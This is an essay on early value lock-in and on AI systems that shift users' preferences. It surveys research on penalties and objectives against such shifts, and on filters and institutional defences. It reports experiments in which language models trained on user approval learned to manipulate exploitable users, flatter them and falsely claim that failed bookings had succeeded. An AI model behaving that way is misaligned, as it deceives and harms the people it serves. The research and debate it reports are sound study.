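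Habermas is concerned about the child who rejects her parents' ambition and still has to live with a body designed to fulfil it. He does not claim that genes determine a life, and the daughter might love music and make the ambition her own. He makes an exception for preventing disease, because parents can presume that their child would consent to avoiding an evil that nearly everyone rejects.

Pugh doubts that this exception is as clear as it looks, because ideas of health also contain values. Some deaf parents, for example, do not consider deafness an affliction. Presuming consent to moral views is even riskier. Anna can safely presume that later people will not want to be slaves, but she cannot safely presume that they will want a ban on beef.

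A child can argue with an AI tutor, which makes it seem closer to a parent than to a gene. But suppose its developers designed it so that nothing she says can change its aim, and they have since died. Then the people who could have released her from their expectation are gone. *What is the Habermasian Perspective on New Genetic Technologies?* defends a version of Habermas's argument that focuses on how future societies might form individuals in radically different ways. That version bears on tutors as well as genes.

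Joel Feinberg, a legal philosopher, supplied another basis for the charge. He held that children have "rights-in-trust", which adults must save for them until they are old enough to use them. In a passage that Millum quotes in *Foundation of Child's Right to Open Future*, Feinberg says that adults can violate these rights "in advance". In an example from *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), cutting off a baby's legs violates her right to walk later. Permanent commitments could likewise take choices from people before they were able to make them. Children eventually take over control from their trustees, but later generations under lock-in never would.

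Feinberg wanted courts to send children into adulthood with as many opportunities as possible. This standard is hard to apply because an Amish upbringing closes off most careers, a mainstream upbringing closes off much of what Amish life offers, and neither set of options contains the other. In *No right to an open future*, Millum goes further and finds no compelling argument for a distinctive right to an open future. He thinks the justified claims rest on children's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. The charge against early commitment can survive this criticism, because later people have a strong interest in being able to correct their ancestors' mistakes, whether or not they also have such a right.

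### Property, laws and minds

How serious the charge is depends on what the commitment binds. Suppose Anna leaves her savings to a cattle sanctuary and appoints an AI system to run it, with instructions never to sell the land. Her grandchildren lose an inheritance, but they can think what they like about cattle, so they have little ground for saying she manipulated them.

The objection gets stronger as the bequest gets larger. If trusts like Anna's owned most of the country's farmland, living people would depend on terms set by the dead for their food. Jefferson thought a legislature could give land to churches and hospitals for its own time, but not forever. The sanctuary's manager might also start spending its income on persuading the public, and Anna's bequest would then influence public opinion as well as the use of her land.

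An unrepealable ban on beef takes away an option from everyone, but people can see the ban, object to it and say why, so it is closer to coercion than to manipulation. They may still have a serious complaint about their freedom. Schmidt's *The Freedom of Future People* mentions a court that held that a climate bill violated a constitutional duty to protect freedom over time, because it left too much of the reduction in emissions to the future. The preamble to the United States Constitution, which Schmidt also quotes, promises liberty to "our Posterity", but the Constitution is hard for later generations to amend.

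A ban on beef can affect values too. People who have never seen beef on a menu may not want it, much as the fox in Aesop's fable stopped wanting the grapes it couldn't reach. After a few generations, people may see the ban as legitimate because of attitudes the ban itself produced.

The charge of manipulation is strongest against commitments that shape minds directly. People can campaign against a ban, but they will never campaign for an alternative that their tutors have made unthinkable. The worst case combines all three acts: tutors instill the approved concern, a constitution protects the tutors, and AI systems that own the necessary resources enforce the constitution. On some accounts of manipulation, sincere educators would not be manipulating anyone, but the children would still be no better able to question what they had learned.

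### Whether people not yet born can have a complaint

Supporters may reply that people who do not exist yet have no values to subvert. The association would destroy a concern Anna already has, whereas the tutors would give children their first view of cattle. In *Ontology and the Paradox of Future Generations*, Earl points out that three plausible claims conflict: we have moral obligations to future generations, future generations do not exist, and we can have obligations only to what exists. He concludes that we have no obligations to future generations.

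Carlsmith gives an example that supports the reply. A boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. Someone diverts it towards a button that will create Bill, who cares about moral duties. Carlsmith says this person has not brainwashed Sally, since choosing who will exist is different from changing someone who already exists.

But the tutors would be spending years teaching children who are already alive and suppressing doubts the children actually had, rather than choosing who exists. Carlsmith himself notes that today's AI training does not look like creating a mind from scratch and that it raises more serious worries about brainwashing, and both points also apply to raising children.

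Earl's conclusion is also hard to accept. If Anna buried a poison that would leak in a hundred years, most people would say she had wronged its victims, although none of them existed when she buried it. Supporters of early commitment can't easily rely on Earl's conclusion either, because many of them want to commit early for the sake of future people. If nobody has obligations to those people, supporters have to justify early commitment by what they themselves want the future to contain.

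### Education and conditioning

Another reply is that every generation inevitably shapes the next. Raising children seems to require shaping their values, yet imposing one's idea of a good life on other people seems wrong. Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, calls this the liberal dilemma of childrearing. If parents refused to teach a child anything about right and wrong, her friends and apps would shape her values instead.

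This reply shows that influence is unavoidable, but not that every kind of influence is acceptable. Suppose two schools want their pupils to care about cattle. In one, teachers give their reasons, take the class to a farm, and ask everyone to write the best case for eating beef. In the other, an AI tutor praises each sign of concern and changes the subject whenever a pupil has doubts. Both schools may produce the same number of vegetarians, but if their view of cattle is mistaken, only the first school's pupils are likely to find out, because they learned to argue the other side.

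A pupil who understands both cases and decides to eat beef disappoints her teachers in the first school, but she has learned what they set out to teach. The designers of the AI tutor would see her decision as a fault to fix. Asking what a school would do about her is a practical way to distinguish education that equips pupils to criticize what they are taught from conditioning that removes their ability to do so.

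Many real cases fall in between. Small children learn not to kick the dog long before they can follow an argument about it. Some communities regard the habit of criticism as a threat to their way of life, so teaching children to criticize means taking a side. But a habit learned at three does little harm to a person's freedom if she later gets the means to question it, and a community can pass on its faith without making its children unable to understand other faiths.

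Supporters can also argue that successors would be no freer without an early commitment, because somebody else's AI systems would shape them. If the beef producers' association is about to condition every child in the country, Anna's tutors would only change who does the conditioning. If those were the only options, she might be justified in choosing the less harmful one. The children would still have a complaint against her, though a weaker one than against the association.

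Usually she could instead stop the association from conditioning children without conditioning them herself. Even a contest between persuaders may leave children freer than a single permanent winner would, because they can notice that the persuaders disagree. They lose this advantage if each child hears from only one assistant.

### Hanson and Carlsmith on drift between generations

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that large changes in values between generations are normal. He attributes past changes mostly to competition, chance, and economic and technological change, and much less to people reasoning their way to better values. He expects values to keep changing even without AI, so that people ten generations from now would have values very different from ours. He concludes that it is arbitrary to fear future AI systems much more than future humans. He also reminds people who want to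 control the future that they are glad the ancient Greeks did not manage to make them more Greek.

Carlsmith rejects this appeal to gladness. Almost anyone is glad that the process that created them did not produce someone with different values instead. If people carelessly created a civilization devoted to maximizing suffering, its members would be glad that nobody had interfered. He suggests it is better to ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad on reflection. If Aristotle would see that slavery is wrong once someone explained it to him, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

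Hanson cannot easily accept that defence of letting values change, because he denies that reason had much to do with the changes. He seems to think that the Greeks would be horrified by modern values even on reflection, and that people today should control future values as little as the Greeks did. Carlsmith replies that this would probably lead to a future that would horrify us on reflection. If letting values drift would leave the future worthless by our standards, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to seek more influence over it. Carlsmith is not sure that Hanson has the history right, and suspects that the Greeks would be less appalled than Hanson thinks.

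Carlsmith does not take this as a case for lock-in. He says people can try to prevent a worthless future and still leave room for moral progress they would endorse on reflection. He is also somewhat uncomfortable with controlling what future people value, even when the alternative looks terrible, and thinks people working on AI alignment should take such discomfort seriously.

His answer gives Anna a reason to care what her great-grandchildren will value, but it does not entitle her to shape those values by any method she likes. His objection to the test of gladness also applies to the use of tutors. If Anna predicts that the children will one day thank her for their concern for cattle, she is predicting only that the tutors will succeed, and the beef producers' association could make the same prediction about its own influence on its customers.

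### Commitments that successors can undo

Early commitments best withstand the charge of manipulation when later people can understand, contest and repeal them. Anna's generation could ban beef by an ordinary law, publish its reasons along with the strongest objections, and run schools that teach the case for and against the ban. It could also build AI systems whose goals can be inspected and changed by the people alive at the time. Her sanctuary also withstands the charge, as long as bequests like it leave later generations enough land.

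Repeal has to be possible in practice, as Jefferson insisted. A clause that lets voters end the ban does little if the AI systems that inform them always defend the ban. Expiry dates could help, although Madison's warnings about lapses and factions would apply to them.

Supporters of early commitment will object that a repealable commitment fails exactly when people need it. If the association's AI systems corrupt Anna's grandchildren, the grandchildren will vote to repeal the ban. The risk is real, but Anna can reduce it by entrenching something narrower than the ban, such as a rule that nobody, including her own generation, may condition children or hide opposing arguments from them. That rule would still bind people who never agreed to it, but they could judge for themselves whether Anna was right about cattle.

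Jefferson allowed an exception of this kind in his 1824 letter, where he wrote that a later majority may change anything except "the inherent and unalienable rights of man". But he enslaved people at the time, so later generations also needed the power to extend those rights to people he had left out.

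## Penalizing AI systems for changing preferences

A rule against conditioning children or hiding arguments from them would restrain people, but AI systems can change what people want even without being told to. Some researchers have therefore tried to build the restraint into the systems, by penalizing them for changing their users' preferences.

### Why changing users pays

Suppose a cooking app earns points when Anna enjoys what it shows her, and its developers train it to collect as many points as possible over ten rounds. If it serves her existing tastes, it earns 1 point a round, or 10 in all. If it instead uses the first round to shift her tastes towards dishes that are easier to supply, it earns 0 points in that round and 2 in each of the other nine, or 18 in all. The scoring therefore rewards the app for changing her tastes, even though the developers never asked for that. Carroll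 and colleagues note in their 2023 paper on manipulation that a system may still fail to act on such an incentive, for example because it has too little data.

Developers could subtract a penalty of *k* points for the shift. Shifting then earns 18 − *k*, so the penalty prevents it only if *k* is more than 8. Over *T* rounds, serving earns *T* points and shifting earns 2(*T* − 1) before the penalty, so *k* has to exceed *T* − 2, which grows with the number of rounds and reaches 98 for a hundred. Developers could avoid raising the penalty for longer runs by instead subtracting 1 point for every round in which Anna's tastes remain shifted, which would cancel the extra point the app earns in each of those rounds.

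Either penalty would also stop a change that Anna wanted. Suppose she asked the app to help her enjoy vegetables. The first round is unpleasant, and the next nine please her twice as much as before. The points are the same as in the first case, so any penalty large enough to prevent the unwanted shift would also prevent the one she requested.

Another option is to train the app over a shorter period. Over two rounds, shifting earns 2 points, no more than serving does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine this option in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They consider simple cases with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. They prove that if the changed person yields a higher average reward in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by changing her. A shorter period gives a system less time to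 influence anyone and be rewarded for it, but it also leaves out delayed harms. Clickbait gets clicks now but loses users' trust later, so a short-sighted recommender chooses it. YouTube explored planning over longer periods partly to avoid clickbait.

### Predicting and penalizing shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed version of the penalty. The first step is to predict, before anyone uses a new recommender, how it would change people. The researchers train a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed users and what the users chose. The model estimates each user's current preferences from her history. The researchers then use a separate assumption about how preferences lead to choices to predict her choice from that estimate. Training improves the estimates until the predicted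 choices match the real ones. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it make suggestions to the model, add the model's simulated choices to the history, and repeat.

Next they need a baseline, a path that preferences could take without causing concern. They use two: the user's starting preferences, and the path her preferences would take if she saw randomly chosen items, which stands in for having no recommender. Ideally, they would compare her with someone who could see and consider everything available, but no such person exists.

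The third step is to measure the gap between the predicted path and the baseline. The researchers compare how much the user values the items she chose with how much she would have valued them on the baseline path, rather than measuring how far her preferences have moved. If Anna now gives a roast recipe 2 points and would have given it 0 without the app, the gap for that round is 2.

Finally, the researchers train the recommender on a score that combines how well items suit the user's current preferences, her starting preferences, and the preferences she would have had if shown random items. All three counted equally in the experiments. The table shows average results for simulated users, whose true preferences they knew.

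| Recommender | Fit with current preferences | Fit with starting preferences | Fit with random-item preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender pleased users most, but only after changing their preferences. Judged by their original preferences, the choices it led them to make had slightly negative value. The penalty removed most of this effect but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalized recommenders did well on the measures used to train them, which shows that the method can optimize those measures but not that they are the right ones to use.

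A company could not observe its users' true preferences, so it would have to rely on the predictive model. A long-term recommender trained only on the model's simulated choices did almost as well as one trained on the "real" simulated users. But the model overestimated how well the unpenalized long-term recommender fit users' starting preferences, giving a figure of 1.28 when the true one was −0.08. It still ranked the penalized system above the unpenalized one, so an auditor would have known which was worse but underestimated the difference.

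Carroll and colleagues built their simulation so that a system would benefit from changing users' preferences, and they caution that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways. They also use "preferences" to mean whatever explains a person's immediate choices, and acknowledge that this is a poor guide to what she wants in the long term. Such a measure would detect a change in Anna's appetite for roasts more readily than a change in her concern for cattle.

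### Removing the incentive without measuring the change

Another method removes the system's incentive to change people, so nobody has to decide how large the penalty should be. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) first mark as "delicate" any part of the world that is hard to specify a goal for and easy to harm by deliberate action, as political beliefs may be. An action can affect the system's reward through several causal paths, and a path-specific objective counts only the effects that do not pass through the delicate part.

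The training scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default behaviour. For the cooking app, it scores every plan as if Anna had the tastes she would have had anyway. The plan to shift her tastes earns 0 in the first round and at most 1 in each later round, because the imagined Anna never acquires the new tastes. Its total is at most 9, which is less than the 10 for serving her, so no penalty is needed.

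Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary system pushes her into a river and takes the short way. If her position counts as delicate, the training scores the short way as if she were still blocking it, so the robot takes the long way. If she falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way, because the training removes its reason to push her in but still lets it respond to where she actually is.

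Their second experiment used a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' interests but did not stop it, and it did not meaningfully reduce the accuracy of the recommendations. Even random recommendations changed users' interests somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they repeated the same topics.

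So the method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives clumsy handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but acknowledge that stability is hard to prove. Anna's tastes may not be stable. An app with no incentive to change her could still promote photographs of roasts because they draw the most responses today, and her tastes could shift toward roasts.

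In the terms of Carroll and colleagues' 2023 paper, such methods hide an incentive instead of removing it, because the training relies on a deliberately incorrect picture of cause and effect. The app could still profit from changing Anna, but its training leaves that profit out. Someone also has to decide what is delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. In their simulation, they protected users' interests but not users' loyalty to the service, assuming there is nothing wrong with earning loyalty by serving people well. But loyalty may be what most needs protecting in someone who spends every evening with the app.

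Neither method accounts for the user's meta-preferences, so both can block a change she would welcome. Ashton and Franklin point out that blocking such a change can itself do harm, because it may leave her with a taste she would rather lose.

### When the AI can change the standard

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues asks whether a better objective could solve the problem. In the usual mathematical model of an AI system's decisions, a single reward function scores every action. Their model adds the person's cognitive state, written θ, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions. Each state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move her from one state to another. The designers therefore have to choose whose evaluation counts. Two of the options are:

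Each moment's self: R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + …

The starting self: R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₀, a₁) + R(θ₀, a₂) + …

Here *a* is the system's action in each round and R(θ, *a*) is the score that a person in state θ gives it.

Suppose Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. He scores being left alone at 10 and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. If an AI system shows him one anyway, he becomes a believer and then scores further theories at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over ten rounds, a system that scores each round by Bob's preferences at the time earns 800 by converting him and only 100 by leaving him alone. By his starting preferences, ten rounds of conspiracy theories are worth −1,000.

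When Diana is tired, she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she has more energy and wants the nudges, including the ones she would resent when tired. Carroll and colleagues give her the same scores as Bob. Many people would protect Bob and nudge Diana, but no formula that uses only these scores can treat the two differently. The table shows what each of the paper's eight objectives implies for both of them over ten rounds.

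| Objective | What the system maximizes | Bob and Diana |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each round's score from the person as she is then | Changes both |
| Final | All rounds, scored by the person she ends up as | Changes both |
| Initial | All rounds, scored by the person she was at first | Leaves both alone |
| Natural shifts | All rounds, scored by the person she would have become without the system | Leaves both alone |
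| Constrained real-time | The real-time score, provided that her preferences develop as they would have without the system | Leaves both alone |
| Myopic | The current round only | Leaves both alone |
| Privileged | All rounds, scored by one version of her that the designers trust | Depends on the version |
| Unambiguous improvement | An outcome that no version of her considers worse than having no system | Leaves both alone |

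The real-time and final objectives permit the influence that a penalty is meant to prevent. Training a chatbot on people's approval resembles using the final objective, because people judge a reply after it may already have influenced them. The myopic objective protects Bob from this influence but leads the system to choose clickbait.

A system judged by Bob's starting self cannot improve its score by changing the judge. But if Bob is already a believer when training starts, the system will keep him one, and it will try to convert him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also describe a robot in a cooking game whose human partner at first cares only about the score and about delivering plates. If she handled onions, she would begin to enjoy it. A robot that serves her starting preferences would therefore have a reason to stop her from picking up an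 onion, even when picking one up would help them win.

This objective can also push people away from their starting preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that follows his starting preferences encourages him to become one. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him. The natural-shifts objective gives the same result, because without the system he would have kept wanting to be a poet.

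The constrained objective and the unambiguous-improvement objective avoid these failures by forbidding nearly everything. The second gives every version of the person a veto, so the tired Diana can always keep the trainer quiet. In many cases, the only permitted policy is to do nothing. The privileged objective works well if the designers choose the right version of the person, but deciding which version is right was the original problem.

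Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to choose between systems that do little and systems that rely on contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat someone whose preferences change. Their model can't directly represent people's wishes about how their own preferences should change, and they suggest adding this. The model could then distinguish the case where Diana hired her trainer to overrule her from the case where she did not.

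### Language models trained on user feedback

Language models can learn to exploit users even in very short conversations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from simulated users. The conversations lasted one or two turns and covered personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in most cases. After a few rounds of training for approval, it encouraged harmful choices and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

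The researchers then made only some users easy to exploit. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves, and it treated them badly while treating everyone else properly. A penalty based on the average user would be nearly useless against this, because if a system moves 2% of its users by 10 points and leaves the rest alone, the average shift is only 0.2 points.

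Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing ordinary safety training into the process did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another AI model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led the model to learn subtler forms of manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for flattery and abusive language.

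Other language models played the users, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The results therefore show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it does so in commercial systems. In one setting, users who took a harmful risk enjoyed it and rated the model more highly, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. They argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users give feedback that rewards harm.

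Later events make the concern less hypothetical. OpenAI partly blamed users' thumbs-up clicks for its flattering version of GPT-4o. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that newer models also flatter people more when those people seem closed to other views, though this does not show that the models learned to exploit them.

Personalization could strengthen both the danger and the remedy. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on averaged preferences serves an average user who doesn't exist. She wants models to learn each person's preferences and keep updating them from ratings, corrections and engagement. She names value lock-in and psychological manipulation as risks, but considers them manageable if the same safety limits apply to every personalized model. Her position paper does not test whether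 such limits would work.

Her proposal runs into the problem of whether an assistant should serve a user's current preferences or the ones they started with. An assistant that keeps updating its picture of Anna can gain by changing her, but one that never updates it holds her to what she used to want. Detailed knowledge of Anna would make it easier to predict how an assistant might shift her preferences, but also to find out what would shift them.

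### Which baseline and which distance

Any baseline can be criticized because earlier influences shaped it too, but the choice of baseline still matters in practice. Suppose Anna's interest in meat recipes rises from 3 out of 10 to 7 after a year with the app. If the baseline is her starting point, the app has raised her interest by 4 points. If the baseline is where her interest would have been without the app, and it would have reached 5 anyway because she has been cooking for her father, the app has raised it by 2. If it would have fallen to 1, the app has raised it by 6. The starting point is easy to record, but using it holds the app responsible for her father's influence. The second baseline is fairer, but someone has to estimate what would have happened without the app.

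The random feed that Carroll and colleagues used in 2022 is not neutral either. If 80% of the recipes on the app contain meat, a random selection will mostly show meat, and a drift in users' tastes towards meat will count as natural. The beef producers' association could move the baseline by uploading thousands of recipes.

The choice of distance measure determines which preference changes the penalty detects. A measure based on engagement gives the most weight to preferences that affect many clicks. Anna's taste in desserts might affect hundreds of clicks a year and her concern for cattle only a few, but she would mind losing that concern far more. Asking her which changes would matter most would help, but she might not think of changes she has never had reason to fear.

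### Who sets the penalty

In the ten-round example, the company loses 8 points per user under an effective penalty. If it were free to choose *k*, it would therefore prefer a number below 8, so that it could announce a penalty and still shift its users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues expect commercial pressures to often conflict with users' well-being. A regulator would have less reason to set the penalty too low, but it would need access to the company's predictions, and a government might be tempted to exempt changes it liked. Anna could set the penalty herself, low for food and high for politics, as long as the app could not influence her choice.

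A moderate penalty prevents only the shifts that gain the app little. If *k* is 5, the app will still make every shift that earns it more than 5 extra points. Those are the shifts that benefit the app most, and there is no reason to expect them to be the ones users would welcome.

### Whether a strict penalty is an early commitment

A strict penalty comes close to early value commitment when the baseline is the user's starting preferences. Suppose a friend persuades Anna that shrimp can suffer, and she loses her taste for prawns. The app is now penalized for a change it did not cause, and it can end the penalty by getting her to like prawns again. It therefore has an incentive to restore her old preferences, although nobody decided that those preferences were good. The 2022 experiment shows a trace of this effect. The penalized long-term recommender led users to choices that suited their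 starting preferences better than their current ones, by 6.21 to 5.28.

With the other baseline, the app incurs no penalty when a friend changes Anna's mind, but it would incur one for undoing the change. A path-specific objective also gives it no reason to interfere. These designs restrict what one system may do to her, but they don't protect her from anyone else's influence.

That freedom shrinks as AI systems supply more of what people read and hear. Suppose Anna asks an assistant for the best case against eating shrimp. A good answer might change what she cares about, so a strict penalty would give the assistant a reason to offer a weak one. If every assistant worked this way, people could learn new facts from them but would rarely hear an argument strong enough to change their values. The penalty would protect whatever values people held when it took effect, even though no one had voted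 for it.

Developers could reverse such a commitment by lowering *k*, so it would be far weaker than lock-in. But they would need a reason to lower it, and they might not find one in users' reports. Carroll and colleagues point out that regularly retraining a system on people's latest preferences may not free them, because someone the system has kept in one state may ask to stay there.

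## Defenses that leave values open to revision

If every assistant avoided changing Anna's values, she might never hear an argument that would improve them. A better defence would stop the beef producers' association from wearing down her concern for cattle while still letting a good argument change it. Any such defence must keep people able to notice and reverse corruption of their values without locking those values in place.

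### Separating deliberation from competition

Christiano distinguishes two activities that shape what people value. Deliberation is working out what we want by thinking, learning and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, buying advertisements, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He fears that competition pushes people towards whatever views help them win, and that AI will make competition faster and more complicated. He wants to "decouple" the two, so that the outcome of competition does not affect what people conclude.

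Suppose Anna runs a lentil company and Tom, her rival, sells beef. They could agree to stop competing until they have worked out what they think about cattle. But ordinary business growth could also give one of them an advantage later, so they would have to halt that too. Under decoupling, they keep competing, but through AI systems that earn money for them and keep them safe. Anna can then think about cattle for years without falling behind and, once she has decided, tell her system how to use its gains. Eventually AI systems would compete so much better than people that it would hardly matter whether she took part.

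This arrangement leaves Anna's values open to change, because her AI system protects her money and safety, not her opinions. Christiano imagines people changing slowly and in familiar ways, by talking, refining their norms and raising new generations. But the arrangement works only if AI systems do what their owners want. If the most competitive systems have goals of their own, people must either fall behind or hand their influence to systems that may not give it back.

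Christiano admits that deliberation cannot be fully decoupled from competition, because persuasion is part of both. Anna needs to talk to Tom to understand the case for beef, but the conversation also gives him a chance to mislead her. Each has a reason to get smarter quickly to out-argue the other, even if both would rather take their time. They could deliberate separately, but then they would not learn from each other, and when they met again, neither could be sure the other was still acting in good faith. Sharing detailed records of their years apart might restore some trust. They could also agree in advance not to use certain kinds of manipulation, though Christiano expects all of this to be messy.

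Christiano's discussion suggests a narrower use for the closing-window argument. Before Anna and Tom know whose company will win, both have reason to promise that the winner will treat the loser with respect. Afterward, the winner has much less reason to promise anything. If they don't have time for a full agreement, Christiano suggests a minimal one, such as dividing resources later in the way they would have agreed to before they knew the result. This commits them early to a way of settling their disagreement but leaves the question of beef open.

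He also worries that decoupling would remove a useful check on bad thinking. Today, communities that reason badly tend to lose influence to those with more accurate beliefs, and so do people who never think seriously about how to use their resources. If AI systems preserved everyone's share, such people could spend vast resources on projects that nobody really likes. Christiano leans towards decoupling anyway, perhaps with safer forms of competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live. Competition is also a less useful check on values than on beliefs, since a beef company will lose money if it is wrong about the price of feed but may do very well if it is wrong about whether cattle matter morally.

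### Filters and honest philosophy

Even if AI systems do all the competing for Anna, she still has to decide which messages to read. When Dai asked how people would avoid manipulative content without retreating into closed groups, Christiano described several layers of protection. Anna would ignore most messages from strangers. Senders might have to accept legal liability or pay a deposit that they would lose if a message proved harmful, so they would be penalized for an attack even if she discovered it late. Automated systems would read messages first and report their likely effects to her.

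One argument is that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. If a system writes a thousand messages and picks the one most likely to lead its target into a mistake, an equally capable defender can predict the same mistake. The defender can then warn the target or discount what the target says afterwards.

Suppose her assistant is 60% sure that, after careful reflection, she would conclude that eating beef is wrong. What she says in conversation normally matches her considered view 80% of the time. If she says that eating beef is fine, the assistant should lower its estimate to about 27%. But suppose she has just read a message that makes people say this 90% of the time, whatever they would conclude on reflection. Her statement is then no evidence about her considered view, and the estimate should stay at 60%. An attacker who knows no more than the assistant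 cannot push the estimate in a direction he chooses.

Dai had in mind a different attack, in which the attacker's system holds what looks like a normal conversation about ethics, perhaps over years, and steers it towards a chosen conclusion while avoiding anything a filter would flag. The conversation may contain a philosophical mistake that neither Anna nor her assistant can detect. To detect it reliably, they would need to know which kinds of reasoning lead to true philosophical conclusions, and nobody has worked that out.

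Christiano replied that a pattern would show up over time. Suppose half of an honest stranger's remarks push Anna towards eating beef and half push her away from it. The attacker's system drafts four such remarks each turn and sends the one that pushes her furthest towards beef, so about 94% of the remarks she reads push that way. If her assistant initially sees a 5% chance that she is being manipulated, five remarks in a row that push her towards beef should raise its estimate to about 55%, and ten to about 97%.

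But a sincere farmer with a strong case would also push her towards beef nearly every time. The assistant never sees the drafts the attacker threw away, so it cannot use this method to tell the attacker from the farmer. Christiano acknowledged this gap but thought it would matter only when the right conclusion depends on things other people know and Anna and her assistant do not, or when she wants to rely on a process that involves other people. This may usually be the case in ethics, since people learn from one another's experiences and arguments.

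The sceptic who debated Dai proposed a milder filter. The assistant could tell Anna that a letter looks one-sided, or that a different letter would have convinced her of the opposite, and ask whether she still wants to read it. Dai answered that people also fall for bad counterarguments, so the assistant could attach this warning to almost anything. If the assistant also wrote highly persuasive replies to whatever her friends sent, they might stop sending her arguments.

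Christiano's argument is sound when three conditions hold. The defender must match the attacker in skill and in knowledge of Anna, she must use it, and there must be a usable standard for what counts as a mistake. False claims and threats meet the third condition. The persuasion experiments suggest that such a standard would cover much of present AI influence, since the AI systems persuaded people mainly with factual claims, many of them inaccurate. The skill condition is less certain to hold, because the association may be able to afford a much better system than Anna can.

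Dai is right when the defender has no standard for judging whether a change of mind would be a mistake. If the defender instead treats unexpected opinions as suspicious, it starts to decide which moral ideas can spread, as Dai feared. Christiano himself thought the problem might be too hard for civilization to cope with, though not especially hard in principle.

A filter's design therefore matters as much as its accuracy. Anna cannot discover the filter's errors if it silently deletes messages, but if it labels them, keeps the originals and lets her consult a second filter from another developer, she can later find out that it suppressed something worth reading.

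### Delays, expiry dates and separate communities

A society can also keep its values open to revision by committing to procedures. The simplest is a mandatory delay before any irreversible choice. Suppose 45% of voters support a permanent ban on beef, and a chatbot campaign raises support by 13 points, of which only 2 remain a year later, roughly the decline seen in the 2026 political experiments. The ban would pass with 58% just after the campaign, but would fail with 47% if the law required a second vote a year later.

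A delay protects much less against influence that never stops. If Anna's whole country talks to the same assistant every day, voters will be under its influence at both votes. The waiting period helps most if people spend it looking for signs of manipulation, for example by checking what the assistant's developers trained it to do.

An expiry date, or sunset clause, gives people a chance to undo an earlier choice. If voters adopt a bad rule under manipulation and have an even chance of recognising this at each renewal, the rule has about a 97% chance of lapsing within five renewals. But good rules can lapse too, as Madison warned. If manipulators have a 10% chance of defeating a good rule at each renewal, it has only a 59% chance of surviving five. Expiry dates suit a rule about beef better than a rule against manipulation, because manipulators would gain most if the rule that restrains them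 lapsed.

Separate communities can notice changes in values that a single society would miss. If two towns use assistants from different developers and only one town stops caring about cattle, people in both have a reason to ask why. But a town can also trap its members, as the recruit's meditation group did, so separation keeps values open to revision only if people can leave and can hear from outsiders. One of Christiano's readers worried that small groups might still deliberate well but be unable to pass on their insights, because everyone else would suspect manipulation.

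### The long reflection and Hanson's objection

MacAskill's long reflection, the centuries of debate he would like before any irreversible choice, combines several of these procedures on a much larger scale. In passages that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill wants people's values to change through reason, empathy and persuasion based on them, and he does not think that a society's faster growth or higher birth rate shows that it is morally better. He therefore favours some forms of free speech, political experiments, and international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one firm from dominating a market.

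In what MacAskill calls "the lock-in paradox," people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He thinks that if nobody intervened, the ideologies that produced the greatest military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would suppress all others.

Hanson objects that a body powerful enough to make the whole world reflect, and to limit competition between nations, might also be powerful enough to make its own values permanent, the outcome this reflection is meant to prevent. He thinks MacAskill overlooks this danger. Competition may eventually make values converge too, but Hanson guesses that convergence would happen much faster under central regulation. He also expects little from more deliberation, because he thinks reasoning contributed little to past changes in values, though he grants that it probably wouldn't hurt.

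Hanson's objection is strongest against a world authority with broad powers to decide what counts as good reflection. It is weaker against narrow rules that many states enforce on one another, such as a ban on irreversible changes without a waiting period. But narrow rules are easier to break, and one country that ignored them could gain a lasting advantage over the countries still reflecting. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether anyone can make such rules effective without creating the central power he fears. Decoupling would need less central power, because competition could continue, but someone would still have to enforce the agreements against manipulation.

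### The European Union's rules

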